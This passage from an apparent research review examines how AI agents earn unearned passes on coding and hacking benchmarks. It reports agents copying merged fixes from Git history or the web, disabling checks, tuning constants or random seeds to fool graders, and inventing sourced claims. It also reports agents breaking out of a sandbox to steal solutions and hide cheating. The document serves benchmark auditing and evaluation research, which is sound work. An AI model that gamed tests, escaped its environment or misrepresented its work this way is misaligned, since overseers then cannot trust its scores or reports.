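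For agents from late 2024 and 2025, it seems reasonable to guess that between a tenth and a fifth of passes on SWE-bench Verified were wrong. The false-credit rate is higher because it is a share of the tasks an agent failed to solve, and these agents failed relatively few. If the SWE-ABS rejections are all correct and the original tests never failed a good patch, the average agent solved about 59% of tasks and got credit for about 36% of the rest. That is close to the rate for the two strongest robot policies, and near misses are probably the reason here too.

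### Wrong code and code that maintainers would not accept

A patch can also fix the bug but still be unfit to use. Maintainers of large projects expect documentation, new tests and a consistent style, and SWE-bench checks none of these. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, has twice compared test results with human review.

METR (2025) gave an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the human maintainers 1.3 hours on average. The agent passed the developers' tests on 38% of its runs. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its contributions in full, and none could be merged into the project without more work.

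Only 4 of the 15 contributions passed the tests, and 3 of those had correct core functionality, so not all of the passes were false. Their shortcomings were mostly inadequate tests, documentation and formatting. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish the ones that had passed. Four patches are too few to do more than illustrate how different the two standards are.

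In a second, larger comparison, METR (2026) paid four maintainers from the scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest projects to review 296 AI-written patches for 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The patches came from five models released between 2024 and late 2025. METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years earlier, and didn't tell the maintainers who had written each patch.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of those human patches. A single rejection is therefore weak evidence that a patch is bad, so METR divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%. For example, a model with a 34% acceptance rate gets an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, acceptance was on average 24 percentage points below the automated score. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

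They gave a main reason for each rejection, and the reasons have different implications for the success check:

- **The patch doesn't fix the problem, or has bugs.** The tests accepted wrong code, so the pass is unearned.
- **It breaks other code.** The pass is unearned here too, because the pass-to-pass tests exist to prevent exactly this.
- **The code is poor.** It may be verbose or ignore the project's conventions. The agent has fixed the bug, so the pass is earned if the score claims only that.

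The reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers found more patches with faulty core functionality among those that passed. With Claude 4 Opus, more of the rejections were for code quality alone, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved mainly on code quality. GPT-5 did noticeably worse on code quality than the Anthropic models.

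So METR's "roughly half" isn't comparable to the 11% and 19.8% above. It measures how much finished work a score represents, which matters a lot for forecasts. METR also estimates time horizons, meaning the length of task, in human working time, at which an agent succeeds half the time. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the estimate was about 50 minutes based on the automated tests and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' decisions. Both numbers are rough because the tasks in SWE-bench Verified are mostly of similar length. The agents also had one attempt each and no feedback, while a human contributor would normally revise the patch after the first review. METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of meeting the maintainers' standards, and better instructions might well have closed much of the gap.

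### How an agent gets hold of the reference patch

The studies that added tests all treat the reference patch as correct, so an agent that copied it would have scored perfectly. PatchDiff skips patches that match the reference exactly, which made up 15 of the 133 passes in one subset. Short fixes often have only one natural form, so these matches aren't evidence of copying, but the method couldn't have distinguished copied fixes from independent ones.

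METR excluded several runs from its first comparison because the agent had found the human fix on GitHub and copied it. An agent can get the human fix in three main ways.

**Repository history.** Git, the version-control system that these projects use, keeps past versions of the code in a hidden folder. If the task's builders set the visible files back to an old version but leave later versions in that folder, the agent can list the saved changes, find one whose description matches the bug, and print the fix. In one run, Cursor's model Composer 2.5 applied the developers' fix with a single Git command. SWE-bench's maintainers have since removed the later history from its task environments.

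An agent can sometimes copy the fix from a newer version of the software. Many of the projects are libraries in public registries, so an agent can download a later release than the one in the task and copy the file that contains the fix. A newer version may also be on the machine already. In a task about the data-processing tool jq, the agent couldn't reproduce the bug with the installed copy because that copy dated from after the fix. It inferred that someone had already solved the problem and went looking for the solution.

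The projects are public, so the original fix is usually on GitHub next to the issue. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes agents with unrestricted command lines getting fixes both online and from the Git history. One agent found an online copy of SWE-bench that showed the hidden tests and the reference patch. Another obtained the hidden tests and wrote the expected error message into its code, which is grader gaming as well as copying.

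### Cursor's audit and what happened when access closed

Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, measured how common this is. Jain works at Cursor, which makes a coding tool and trains its own models. An auditing agent read 731 traces from Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum effort setting, one for each public SWE-Bench Pro task. The auditor saw the task and the trace, but not whether the run had passed, and judged whether Opus had retrieved the known fix. In 57% of the traces, Opus had found the merged fix or the corrected file on the web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it had taken the fix from the Git history. Opus had retrieved the fix in 63% of the runs that passed.

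Cursor then ran the benchmark again with most of the routes closed. It replaced each repository's history with a single saved version and blocked network access except to package registries that agents need to install software. It did the same for SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark that covers other programming languages.

| Model | Benchmark | Open access | Restricted access | Drop in points |
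|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 (max) | SWE-Bench Pro | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 |
| Composer 2.5 | SWE-Bench Pro | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 |
| Opus 4.8 (max) | Multilingual | 91.16% | 82.03% | 9.1 |
| Composer 2.5 | Multilingual | 79.15% | 71.60% | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | Multilingual | 77.80% | 74.40% | 3.4 |
| Opus 4.6 (max) | Multilingual | 76.33% | 76.06% | 0.3 |

The changes are large enough to reverse comparisons between models. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2.5 beats Opus 4.6 by almost 3 points with open access but loses by more than 4 with restricted access. Composer also had the largest drop on SWE-Bench Pro, a result its own developer has little reason to exaggerate.

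The drop for Opus 4.8 is much smaller than the amount of copying would suggest. If 63% of its passes on SWE-Bench Pro used a retrieved fix, those passes account for about 55 points of its 87.1% score. Its score would have fallen to about 32% if it couldn't solve any of those tasks alone, but it fell only to 73%. So Opus could apparently have written a passing fix itself in roughly three-quarters of the cases where it copied one.

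Dan and colleagues also report that a frontier model had copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 tasks that it solved. When they blocked the site, the model still passed 237 of those tasks (68%). Evaluators have to block access to the answer and rerun the task to find out whether an agent that copied could have solved it unaided.

The restricted scores are also imperfect measures of coding ability. Blocking the network removes documentation and other legitimate help, which would make the drop overstate the effect of copying. But the registries that Cursor left open may still have offered newer releases containing the fix, and a model may remember a fix from its training data, both of which would make the drop too small. The wording of the instructions also matters, because Jain found that models tried to retrieve answers more often when told to keep working without stopping.

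Jain concludes that newer, more sophisticated models do this far more than older ones. That holds from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8, but the GPT models in the same audit generally had smaller gaps, and the trend doesn't seem to have continued. When Dan and colleagues left the network open for the later Claude Opus 5 on their repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro, only 25 of 642 runs (4%) downloaded the task's own repository, far below the earlier 57%. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because Dan and colleagues had removed the Git history and clarified many of the tasks.

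### Is looking up the fix cheating?

Many engineers would object to calling this cheating. Searching the web, reading a project's history and checking whether a newer release has fixed the bug are all part of the job. An engineer who found the official fix but ignored it to work out another would be wasting the employer's time. If the evaluator provided a network connection and didn't forbid using it, the agent did what a sensible person would do.

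The objection is right about the agent's conduct, but it doesn't resolve what the score measures. People mostly use coding scores to judge whether an agent can fix open bugs in their own software. An agent that passes by finding the merged fix has shown that it can search, recognise the right change and apply it, but those abilities don't help when nobody has written the fix yet.

A practical test is whether the material the agent used would also exist in the situation the score is supposed to predict. The answer depends on the claim being made, as these two examples show.

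| What the agent uses | Claim: it can fix bugs that are still open | Claim: it can bring existing fixes to an older version |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation for a library | allowed | allowed |
| Project history from before the bug report | allowed | allowed |
| A solution suggested in the issue itself | allowed | allowed |
| The merged fix for the same bug | not allowed | allowed |
| The benchmark's hidden tests or answer file | not allowed | not allowed |

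The second claim describes a real job, usually called backporting. Companies often run old versions of software for years and need someone to carry individual fixes over to them. An agent doing this job is right to go straight to the official fix.

The third row differs from Aleithan and colleagues, who call it "cheating" when an agent passes because the issue contains the solution. Users who report bugs sometimes suggest the right fix, so an agent will meet such issues in real work and should use the suggestion. An agent that does so has solved the task it was given, though such tasks are easy and a benchmark with too many of them is a poor measure of whether an agent can diagnose a bug.

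Jain takes a similar view of access in general. Some evaluations should leave the web and the repository history open because they test how well an agent uses them. Cursor prefers to build its own tests from private repositories, where an agent can use its normal tools without finding the answer. SWE-Bench Pro's tasks come from public projects, and most readers take its scores as evidence of how well an agent fixes new bugs. For that purpose, a pass that depends on the merged fix is unearned, even if the agent broke no rule.

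## Flags captured without the intended attack

Unlike a unit test, which runs the agent's code, a flag check only compares two strings. A match is evidence of an attack only if nobody could have got the flag without one.

### How a flag check works and how a flag can reach an agent

Evaluators plant flags so that one program can check for different kinds of attack. Stealing records from a database, for example, leaves different evidence from running a command on someone else's server. *PACEbench* (2025), a benchmark of practical hacking tasks, gives this reason and also notes that flags prevent an agent from passing by wrongly claiming that its attack worked.

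In *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024), a run scores 1 if the agent submits the correct flag or if the flag appears in the output of one of its commands. An agent that opens a web page containing the flag therefore passes without submitting anything. According to *Capture the Flags* (Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues, 2026), the versions of Cybench and InterCode-CTF (an easier benchmark) in the evaluation framework Inspect also allow three submissions by default.

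Suppose a flag is on the administrator's page of a website, and the intended attack is to get past the login through a flaw in how the site compares passwords. An agent might get the flag in five other ways.

| Route | What happens |
|---|---|
| Exposure | The flag is also in a file that the agent can simply read |
| Write-up | The agent finds a published solution online |
| Recall | The model saw the flag or a solution in training and reproduces it |
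| Guess | The agent tries likely words in the usual flag format |
| Unintended effect | The agent gets in through a different flaw, or triggers the check by some cruder means |

When a challenge has a server, Cybench guards against exposing the flag by giving the agent a copy of the server's files with a dummy flag and keeping the real one only on the server.

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on exploiting specific vulnerabilities in real software. GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags but used the intended vulnerability for only 120 of them. In most such cases that the researchers read, the agent had come across a nearby flaw that was easier to exploit. An evaluator measuring the severity of one vulnerability should reject the other 90 passes, but someone worried about AI-driven attacks in general should count them, because the agent still hacked the software.

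An agent can also capture a flag without any visible attack. For example, if the challenge is a simple cipher, a model may be able to decode the message in its reasoning without running a program.

### Tracing 1,056 flags to their source

Milner and colleagues built a system called CTF-ABACUS to find out which route an agent took. Their August 2026 study covers 1,435 attempts by six models at 240 challenges from InterCode-CTF, CTFTiny, Cybench and a set from the training site Hack The Box. The models are GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen 3.7 Max, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM 5.2. Each attempt had a $3 budget.

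All six models ran in D-CIPHER, a harness in which a planner model delegates work to executor models. CTF-ABACUS processes each trace in five steps.

1. It merges the actions of the planner and the executors into one list in order of time, with the output of each action.
2. A judge model labels each action with a technique and a phase of the attack. The phases come from a professional standard for penetration testing (authorised hacking), and run from gathering information through vulnerability analysis and exploitation to what the attacker does afterwards.
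3. A program finds where the flag first appears. It records whether the source was the task environment, an outside source or the model's own reasoning.
4. The judge model looks for the exploitation act, which is the first action that really exploits the target. It has to ignore false leads such as dummy flags.
5. Fixed rules combine these findings into a verdict on the flag's provenance.

| Where the flag first appears | Exploitation act | Verdict |
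|---|---|---|
| Task environment | earlier in the trace | genuine solve |
| Task environment | none | undemonstrated exploit |
| Outside source | not needed for the verdict | looked up |
| The model's reasoning only | not needed for the verdict | people decide |

Human reviewers give each flag that appears only in reasoning one of five labels: derived (worked out properly), recalled, guessed, leaked from the run's own context, or unclear. They judged that the models had derived 115 of the 127 flags of this kind.

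After excluding 47 runs that they couldn't evaluate, Milner and colleagues had 1,056 recovered flags. The counts below follow from their percentages and subtotals.

| How the agent got the flag | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| After an executed attack | about 770 | 72.9% |
| By reasoning that people verified | 115 | 10.9% |
| Exposed in the environment | 151 | 14.3% |
| Recalled or looked up | 17 | 1.6% |
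| Leaked, guessed or unclear | 3 | 0.3% |

The last three rows make up the 16.2% that Milner and colleagues call unsupported. Exposure was almost nine times as common as published solutions and memorised answers combined, although most criticism of public hacking benchmarks concerns those two. Of the 17 flags in the fourth row, agents recalled nine and looked up eight.

The benchmarks differ a lot. The table shows results for the median model.

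| Benchmark | Runs that recovered a flag | Recovered flags backed by an executed attack |
|---|---|---|
| Hack The Box | 87% | 81% |
| CTFTiny | 86% | 86% |
| InterCode-CTF | 79% | 64% |
| Cybench | 36% | 62% |

Cybench, the hardest of the four, also has the largest share of unsupported flags, at 31.0%. A larger share is expected when many runs fail, because false credit then makes up more of the recorded successes. The percentage rests on few cases, though. Six models attempting 40 challenges and succeeding 36% of the time would recover about 86 flags, about 27 of them unsupported.

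### What an unsupported flag says about the agent

Milner and colleagues describe two unsupported runs in detail. In one, the agent was meant to solve the InterCode-CTF challenge msc_7 by downloading a program and using its help option to reveal the flag. DeepSeek V4 Pro couldn't download the program because the address did not resolve, and it found only empty files on its own machine. The executor model then called the challenge "well-known" and produced the flag from its reasoning.

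The other is the Cybench run in which Claude Opus 4.8 found the flag in the organisers' write-up.

In both runs the target was unreachable, so no agent could have passed by using the intended attack. An evaluator should discard such runs and repair the environment, because counting them as failures would be as wrong as counting them as passes.

Exposed flags are harder to interpret. In a challenge called robust_cbc, all six models recovered a flag that was directly exposed, which reflects the challenge more than the models. But only five challenges exposed the flag to all six. When verified reasoning counts as support, only ten (5.1%) of the 196 challenges where at least one model recovered a flag had no supported flag. With six models, those ten challenges could have produced at most 60 of the 171 unsupported flags, so at least 111 came from challenges where another model's flag was supported.

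A challenge may look mixed because some models attack the target while others notice an easier way to get the flag. Inconsistent labelling could also explain it, since one mislabelled run out of five or six is enough to make a challenge look mixed.

The intended solution can also expose the flag. Honarvar and colleagues identify three InterCode-CTF challenges in which the agent only has to run a script that comes with the challenge, and the instructions hint at this or say so outright. An agent that runs the script has taken no shortcut, but its trace may contain nothing that looks like an attack. Milner and colleagues acknowledge the problem and say that even a human reviewer can't always distinguish an exploit from a shortcut on trivial challenges.

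This could affect a large part of the results. InterCode-CTF supplied 100 of the 240 challenges and, judging by the medians above, accounted for more than half of the flags captured without an executed attack. A pass on one of its trivial challenges is poor evidence of hacking skill because the challenge requires so little.

### How reliable the verdicts are

Security researchers reviewed 92 of the runs without seeing the system's verdicts. They agreed with 93.5% of its verdicts of genuine solves and 86.7% of its verdicts of undemonstrated exploits. If the sample had the same mix as the full set, those rates correspond to 72 of 77 runs and 13 of 15 runs.

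The judge model seems less reliable on exposed flags, but its errors on genuine solves matter more because genuine solves are five times as common. Applying the sample's error rates to all the flags would move about 50 out of the genuine group and about 20 into it, raising the unsupported share from 16.2% to about 19%. This estimate is rough because the sample contained only seven disagreements, but it suggests that judge errors haven't badly inflated the published figure.

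Two judge models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each labelled every trace, and the main results use Claude's labels. An automated audit also scored how well the labels fit the traces, with an average of 98.3 out of 100. This is weaker evidence than the human review because the auditor came from the same model family as the judge.

CTF-ABACUS has no reference solutions, so it can't check whether a "genuine solve" used the intended attack. GPT-5.5's 90 alternative attacks in ExploitGym would probably all have counted as genuine. Because the rules depend on the order of events, an agent that exploits one part of a target and then happens to read an exposed flag elsewhere in it would also get credit for a genuine solve. So 72.9% of flags followed some real attack, but the share that followed the intended one is probably lower.

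All of these results come from one harness at one budget. A harness that blocked outside websites, handled unreachable servers better or gave the model more time to attack could produce a different balance between attacks and shortcuts.

### What happens to scores and rankings

When Milner and colleagues gave credit only for executed attacks, the models' scores fell by 17.4 to 22.6%. These figures appear to be percentage points, because credited flags fell from 1,056 to 770 across roughly 1,400 runs. That lowers the average score from about 75% to 55%, which is a drop of 20 percentage points but a relative drop of 27%.

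This stricter score also removes the 115 flags that models worked out by reasoning. In the rev-76 challenge, all six models derived the flag properly but would get no credit. Removing only the unsupported flags lowers the average by about 12 points, which seems a better estimate of how much the original scores overstate the models' ability.

The order of the models also changed. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.60, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. On individual benchmarks it ranged from -0.06 for Hack The Box to 0.88 for Cybench. But there are only six models, and if two of them have similar scores, a few flags can swap their places. The size of the correction hardly depended on the model, but it varied by benchmark, from 11.4 on CTFTiny to 29.8 on InterCode-CTF. These results are good evidence that the benchmarks need different corrections, but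 weak evidence that any particular model is better or worse than its original rank.

Milner and colleagues tested a way to detect unsupported flags without reconstructing the whole trace. Their detector finds where the flag first appears and looks for suspicious keywords in the command that produced it. It raised an alarm for 29.0% of unsupported flags and 28.2% of those backed by an attack, so an alarm is almost no help in telling them apart. The detector's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 0.28 out of 1.

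The detector fails because the same command can be either an attack or a shortcut. Listing the readable text inside a program file is a normal way to start analysing it, but it is also how an agent would stumble on a flag left there. Telling whether the agent did any analysis requires looking at its earlier steps.

Summaries of whole runs did little better. The most informative feature scored 0.617, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Runs with genuine solves reached the exploitation phase 89% of the time, but runs with shortcuts also reached it 42% of the time. An attempted attack in a trace is therefore poor evidence that the attack produced the flag.

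### What CAISI found in its old logs

CAISI had reached similar conclusions in December 2025 with older models, after searching for specific kinds of cheating in evaluation logs it had collected for other purposes. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes the method. Three reviewer models read each trace together with the intended solution and a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark. Each rated its confidence in its findings from 1 to 10, and CAISI counted findings with an average rating of at least 5.

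People then checked every successful case. That should have removed most false alarms, but it couldn't recover cases that the reviewer models had missed, so Hamin and Edelman present the percentages as lower bounds. The percentages are shares of all logs, including those of failed runs.

| Benchmark | What the agents did | Share of logs |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | found flags or write-ups online | 0.3% |
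| SWE-bench Verified | read a newer version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | disabled checks or wrote code to suit the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's version) | caused the required effect without the intended vulnerability | 4.8% |

The Cybench figure comes from four cases, three with GPT-5 and one with o3. CAISI found none with any other model. The average over all models therefore understates how often GPT-5 did this, and is weak evidence about the more capable agents released since.

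CVE-Bench has no flag to steal in these tasks. The agent has to cause a specific effect on a server, such as creating a file or making the server stop responding, and the check watches for that effect. The GPT-4o run that flooded a server with random data was one of several successes of this kind. Claude Opus 4, o3, o4-mini and o1 also passed tasks without using the intended vulnerability, and several models found the same loopholes in particular tasks. With only 15 tasks in CAISI's version, a few faulty ones could account for most of the 4.8%. (The benchmark's developers have since released a revised version.)

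Real attackers do overwhelm servers, so these runs show some capability. But overwhelming a server takes far less skill than finding the right input to exploit a particular flaw, which the tasks were supposed to measure.

On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI examined one run by each of five models on each of 498 tasks. In two runs, o3 read a newer version of the library to see how its developers had fixed the bug. In five runs, o4-mini passed with code that would clearly not work as a real fix. In one of these, an internal check failed when two sets of data overlapped. The fix suggested in the bug report was to remove the duplicates, but o4-mini disabled the check. Claude Opus 4 sometimes looked at later changes in the project's history, though never at the fix for its own task.

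That makes seven cases in about 2,490 runs. Cursor later found that Claude Opus 4.8 retrieved the known fix in well over half of its runs on SWE-Bench Pro. The benchmarks and settings differ, but a low rate in 2025 is no reason to expect a low rate from newer models.

Failed attempts were much more common than successful ones. Some agents removed the protections from their local copy of a target's code, which had no effect on the real server. Others changed the SWE-bench tests, but the scoring program restores those tests before running them. Some models tried to guess the flag in most of their Cybench attempts, usually by combining words from the challenge description, but they never guessed correctly.

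Reviewers attributed only one of Milner and colleagues' 1,056 flags to a guess. Correct guesses are rare because there are so many possible answers. One Cybench flag, for example, is a four-word phrase. Even an agent that knew this and had narrowed each word down to 1,000 candidates would face a trillion combinations, so three submissions would almost certainly fail.

For Cybench, CAISI reports 0.3% and Milner and colleagues report 31.0%. Much of the gap comes from what they count. The 31.0% is a share of recovered flags, and as a share of all runs it is about 11%. Most unsupported flags in Milner and colleagues' later study were exposed, while CAISI's 0.3% covers only solutions found online. Milner and colleagues found eight looked-up flags in roughly 1,400 runs over four benchmarks, or about 0.6%, which is close to CAISI's figure.

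### Giving an agent web search

Agents looked up far more flags in an experiment that gave them a search tool and told them to use it. *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) ran D-CIPHER with GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 180 challenges from NYU CTF Bench, which reuses competition challenges from 2017 to 2023. The agent had up to three attempts at each challenge. On average, it solved 12.59% of the challenges without web search and 24.07% with it.

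The logs contained 71 cases of what Lee and colleagues call cheating. In 63, the agent copied the flag from an outside source, and in the other eight it followed a published write-up. One agent discovered that the benchmark's own software package included every flag, so it installed the package and read the flag it needed.

These cases may account for the entire gain. The percentages correspond to 68 solved challenges without search and 130 with it, out of 540 for the three models together. If all 71 cases were separate successes, only 59 of the 130 were honest, which is fewer than the agent managed without search. (Some cases may be repeated attempts at the same challenge, in which case the honest total is higher.)

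Search sometimes helped as intended. On a challenge called target_practice, the agent read general guides to hacking competitions, recognised a common type of flaw and wrote a working attack. The agent without search also solved this challenge.

The experiment doesn't measure how often agents look for answers on their own initiative, because the instructions for several types of challenge said that the plan must start with a web search, and gave the example of researching "techniques and solutions". Lee and colleagues defend this because human competitors also begin by searching. That is reasonable during a competition, before anyone has published a solution, but for a challenge from 2018, a search leads directly to the answer. Milner and colleagues used the same harness in its default configuration with much newer models, and the agents looked up only eight of their 1,056 flags, so the instructions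 and tools probably have a large effect on how often agents look up answers.

Cutting off the internet may not stop the most capable models from cheating. OpenAI (2026) reported that models taking ExploitGym without direct internet access had broken out of the test environment and stolen solutions from Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. According to iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating*, OpenAI later revised its account of the motive, saying the agents had already cheated and were trying to learn how to hide it.

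### Old challenges, live competitions and recall

A model can also reproduce a solution from its training data, which leaves much less evidence in the trace. Lee and colleagues studied this by comparing old challenges with new ones. Their system, CTFusion, lets agents compete in live competitions, before solutions exist online. All the agents share one team account, but the system keeps a separate record for each, so one agent's success doesn't mark a challenge as solved for the rest. It forwards only the first correct flag for each challenge to limit the effect on human competitors' rankings.

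They entered five competitions in July and August 2025. The three models ran in two harnesses, D-CIPHER and EnIGMA, neither of which had the added search tool.

| Model | NYU CTF Bench | Live competitions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 16.9% | 7.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.0% | 6.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.4% | 5.1% |
| Average | 14.4% | 6.3% |

Recall is one possible reason for the gap, since many solutions to the old challenges were public before the models' training data ended. The live challenges may also have been harder. CTFtime, a site that tracks these competitions, weights each event by participation, results and voting. The live events averaged 39.6, compared with 31.6 for the old ones, which suggests they were somewhat more difficult. Lee and colleagues say they can't separate the two effects. The live scores also reflect few successes, since the percentages are consistent with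 a total of 176 challenges, of which each pairing of model and harness solved between 9 and 17.

Lee and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of recall by telling the agent to use only its own reasoning and no prior knowledge of the challenge. Across GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, solved challenges fell from 49 to 35 out of 360, a relative drop of 29%. They take this as a sign that much of the original success came from remembered solutions. But the instruction forbade "any pre-trained knowledge", and a model that followed it literally might also have avoided using ordinary security knowledge that it needed. Some of the 14-challenge difference could also be due to chance.

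Lee and colleagues found 71 web lookups by the agent with search, and a separate 29% drop in success rate when they changed the instructions of an agent without search. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) conflates these results, reporting that Lee and colleagues identified 71 "memorization events" and that removing the events lowered the success rate by 29%.

Results from Honarvar and colleagues suggest that newer models rarely depend on remembered flags, at least on easy challenges. They took 16 Python challenges from Cybench and InterCode-CTF, rewrote the code without changing its behaviour, and tested 13 configurations of nine models on the rewritten versions. Replacing all variable, function and class names lowered the success rate only from 98.0% to 97.3%.

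That alone doesn't rule out recall, because the rewritten challenges keep the same flags. Better evidence comes from a version with heavily scrambled and compressed code, where success fell to 28.4%. A model that had memorised a flag wouldn't need to read the code, so it should still have passed. Nearly all the models could solve the three challenges that only require running a script, scrambled or not. On the other 13, the success rate works out at about 12%, and some of those passes came from models that unscrambled the code. Honarvar and colleagues picked challenges that models could already solve, so recall may play a larger part in harder ones, where remembering the answer would help more.

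## How trace audits work and how many unearned passes they find

Milner and colleagues' tracing of flags and CAISI's search of its old logs are both trace audits, in which people or models go through records of what agents did and decide which passes the agents earned. Other groups have audited traces from coding, tool use and office tasks. Those tasks often have no flag to trace, so the auditor has to judge whether the agent did real work to earn the pass.

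### The steps of an audit

Most audits follow roughly this procedure:

1. Collect the traces, usually those of runs that passed.
2. Scan each trace with a program for known warning signs, such as a command that lists a project's later changes.
3. Have a judge model read the whole trace, along with the task and the results of the scan, and label the pass.
4. Have a second judge challenge the label.
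5. Send disputed cases to people or to another model.

Reviewing only the passing runs keeps the work manageable and is enough to estimate how much of a score the agent earned. But it misses failed attempts to cheat, so CAISI and Cursor also searched failed runs.

### Scale AI's two opposed judges

Luo and colleagues at the data company Scale AI audited 3,810 passing traces in 29 groups, each containing one model's runs on one benchmark. The benchmarks were SWE-Bench Pro, MCP-Atlas, Agents' Last Exam, Terminal-Bench 2.1 (tasks carried out from a command line) and SWE Atlas TW (writing tests for existing code).

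The scan looks for access to a project's Git history, contact with outside websites, and use of files connected with grading. If an agent read text from the Git history, the scan also compares it with the agent's submission. In one SWE-Bench Pro task, GPT-5.6 Sol had to write a module for the automation tool Ansible. Sol listed the project's saved changes, found the one that had added the module, and printed the developers' code and tests. The scan found that 78% of the names in that code also appeared in Sol's submission.

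A warning sign alone doesn't show that a pass was unearned, and the scan can miss unearned passes. In an MCP-Atlas task about a malaria trial, Claude Fable 5 noticed that the record it had opened was for an Ebola study. It then found the right trial but still used the Ebola study's start date in its answer. It passed, and the scan found nothing suspicious. The judge model therefore reads every passing trace, whatever the scan finds.

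The judge labels each pass legitimate, unearned, or an unearned violation. Legitimate is the default, and the judge needs evidence to choose anything else. A second judge then argues the other way:

- If the first judge called the pass legitimate, the second tries to build a case that it was a violation, without seeing the first verdict.
- If the first judge called the pass unearned, the second sees the verdict and the reasons for it, and tests whether the evidence holds up.

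When the two disagree, a different model makes the final decision. Disagreements changed the label in 7.9% of cases.

In this design, people checked only a sample of the results and did not settle disputes. CAISI had people confirm every successful case of cheating, which is safer but practical only when the models flag few traces.

### When an unearned pass counts as a violation

Luo and colleagues count a violation only if the trace contains direct evidence of a mechanism, a knowing choice to use it, and a bearing on the grade. Misrepresenting the work counts as a mechanism, and an inherently deceptive act needs no separate proof of intent.

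In one clear violation from SWE Atlas TW, the agent was supposed to write a test file but fetched the project's own version and asked for the text "verbatim". Its submission then contained the same test structure and expected values. The word "verbatim" is evidence that the agent intended to copy the file, and the matching details show that the copied material was in the graded work.

In a Terminal-Bench task, the agent had to work out a long code from an image, and the user had revealed the first six characters. The agent used a constant in its calculation that nothing in the task justified, and the result began with those six characters. If the characters were ordinary hexadecimal digits, a random result would match them about once in 17 million tries, so the agent had almost certainly adjusted the calculation until the result matched.

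Another Terminal-Bench task asks for a program that can beat others in Core War, a game in which programs compete for control of a simulated computer. GPT-5.6 Sol read the simulator's code and found that the random seed depended on a checksum of the competing programs. It added a meaningless number to one of its program's instructions, tried many values and kept the one that produced the most favorable seed. Depending on the value, the program won between 23 and 40 of 100 rounds against one opponent.

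Other passes were unearned but were not violations. On MCP-Atlas, an agent retrieved only the opening lines of an article about artworks, then stated a work's place on the article's list and added, "The article states it directly." The agent probably invented the claim, but Luo and colleagues found no evidence that it had caused the pass. On SWE Atlas TW, an agent passed after writing seven working tests in a new file, although the grading criteria required them to be in an existing one.

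Calling the seven tests unearned seems harsh, since the agent could evidently write tests. Luo and colleagues also count passes as unearned when the patch changes many unrelated files, though they concede in their definition that this doesn't establish an unearned pass. The plain "unearned" label therefore probably covers some good work, and the violation count is more reliable.

The violation count can also be too low. On a task that compares an agent's image with a target, GPT-5.5 measured where its image was wrong and added a correction for part of one row of pixels. This raised the similarity from 0.988 to 0.994, just over the required 0.99. The judges recorded low confidence and did not call it a violation, although many people would call it grader gaming.

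Visible reasoning often makes intent easier to establish. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) cites a benchmark by Thaman in which 72% of gaming episodes included an explicit rationale. For the rest, an auditor has to infer intent from the actions alone. The models also often presented an exploit as legitimate problem-solving, so a judge that trusts their reasoning could be misled.

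### Violation rates on SWE-Bench Pro

Luo and colleagues compare models from the same developer on tasks that all the models passed. Opus 4.7 and Fable 5 both passed the same 49 tasks, and Fable 5.1 also passed 36 of these. A model is counted as having a violation on a task if any of its passing attempts at that task was a violation.

| Model | Passed tasks | Tasks with a violation | Violation rate | 95% interval | Other unearned passes |
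|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 12 | 24% | 15–38% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 36 | 73% | 60–84% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 4 | 11% | 4–25% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 104 | 2 | 2% | 1–7% | 28% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 71 | 68% | 59–76% | 2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0 | 0% | 0–4% | 4% |

The increases came almost entirely from tasks that the older model had passed without a violation. Fable 5 alone committed a violation on 25 tasks, and Opus 4.7 alone did on one. For GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.1, the numbers were 70 and one. But GPT-5.1's 2% looks better than it is, because the judges found another 28% of its passes unearned.

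Selection explains only about 7 points of the later drop. It could have had an effect because a model that stops exploiting a task may fail it, and the comparison leaves out failed tasks. Luo and colleagues checked this by looking at Fable 5 on only the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 also passed. Fable 5 still had violations on 24 of them (67%).

Their counts for the full set of 70 tasks give a surprising picture of the two Fable models. Fable 5 passed 52 tasks, 39 with a violation, which leaves 13. Fable 5.1 passed 36, four with a violation, which leaves 32. The official score fell from 74% to 51%, while the number of tasks passed without a confirmed violation more than doubled. (Fable 5 might have solved some of the 39 unaided, as Opus 4.8 apparently could with many of the fixes it copied.)

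GPT-6 Astra passed 96 of the 104 tasks, including at least 63 of the 71 on which Sol had committed a violation.

### Lower rates on other benchmarks

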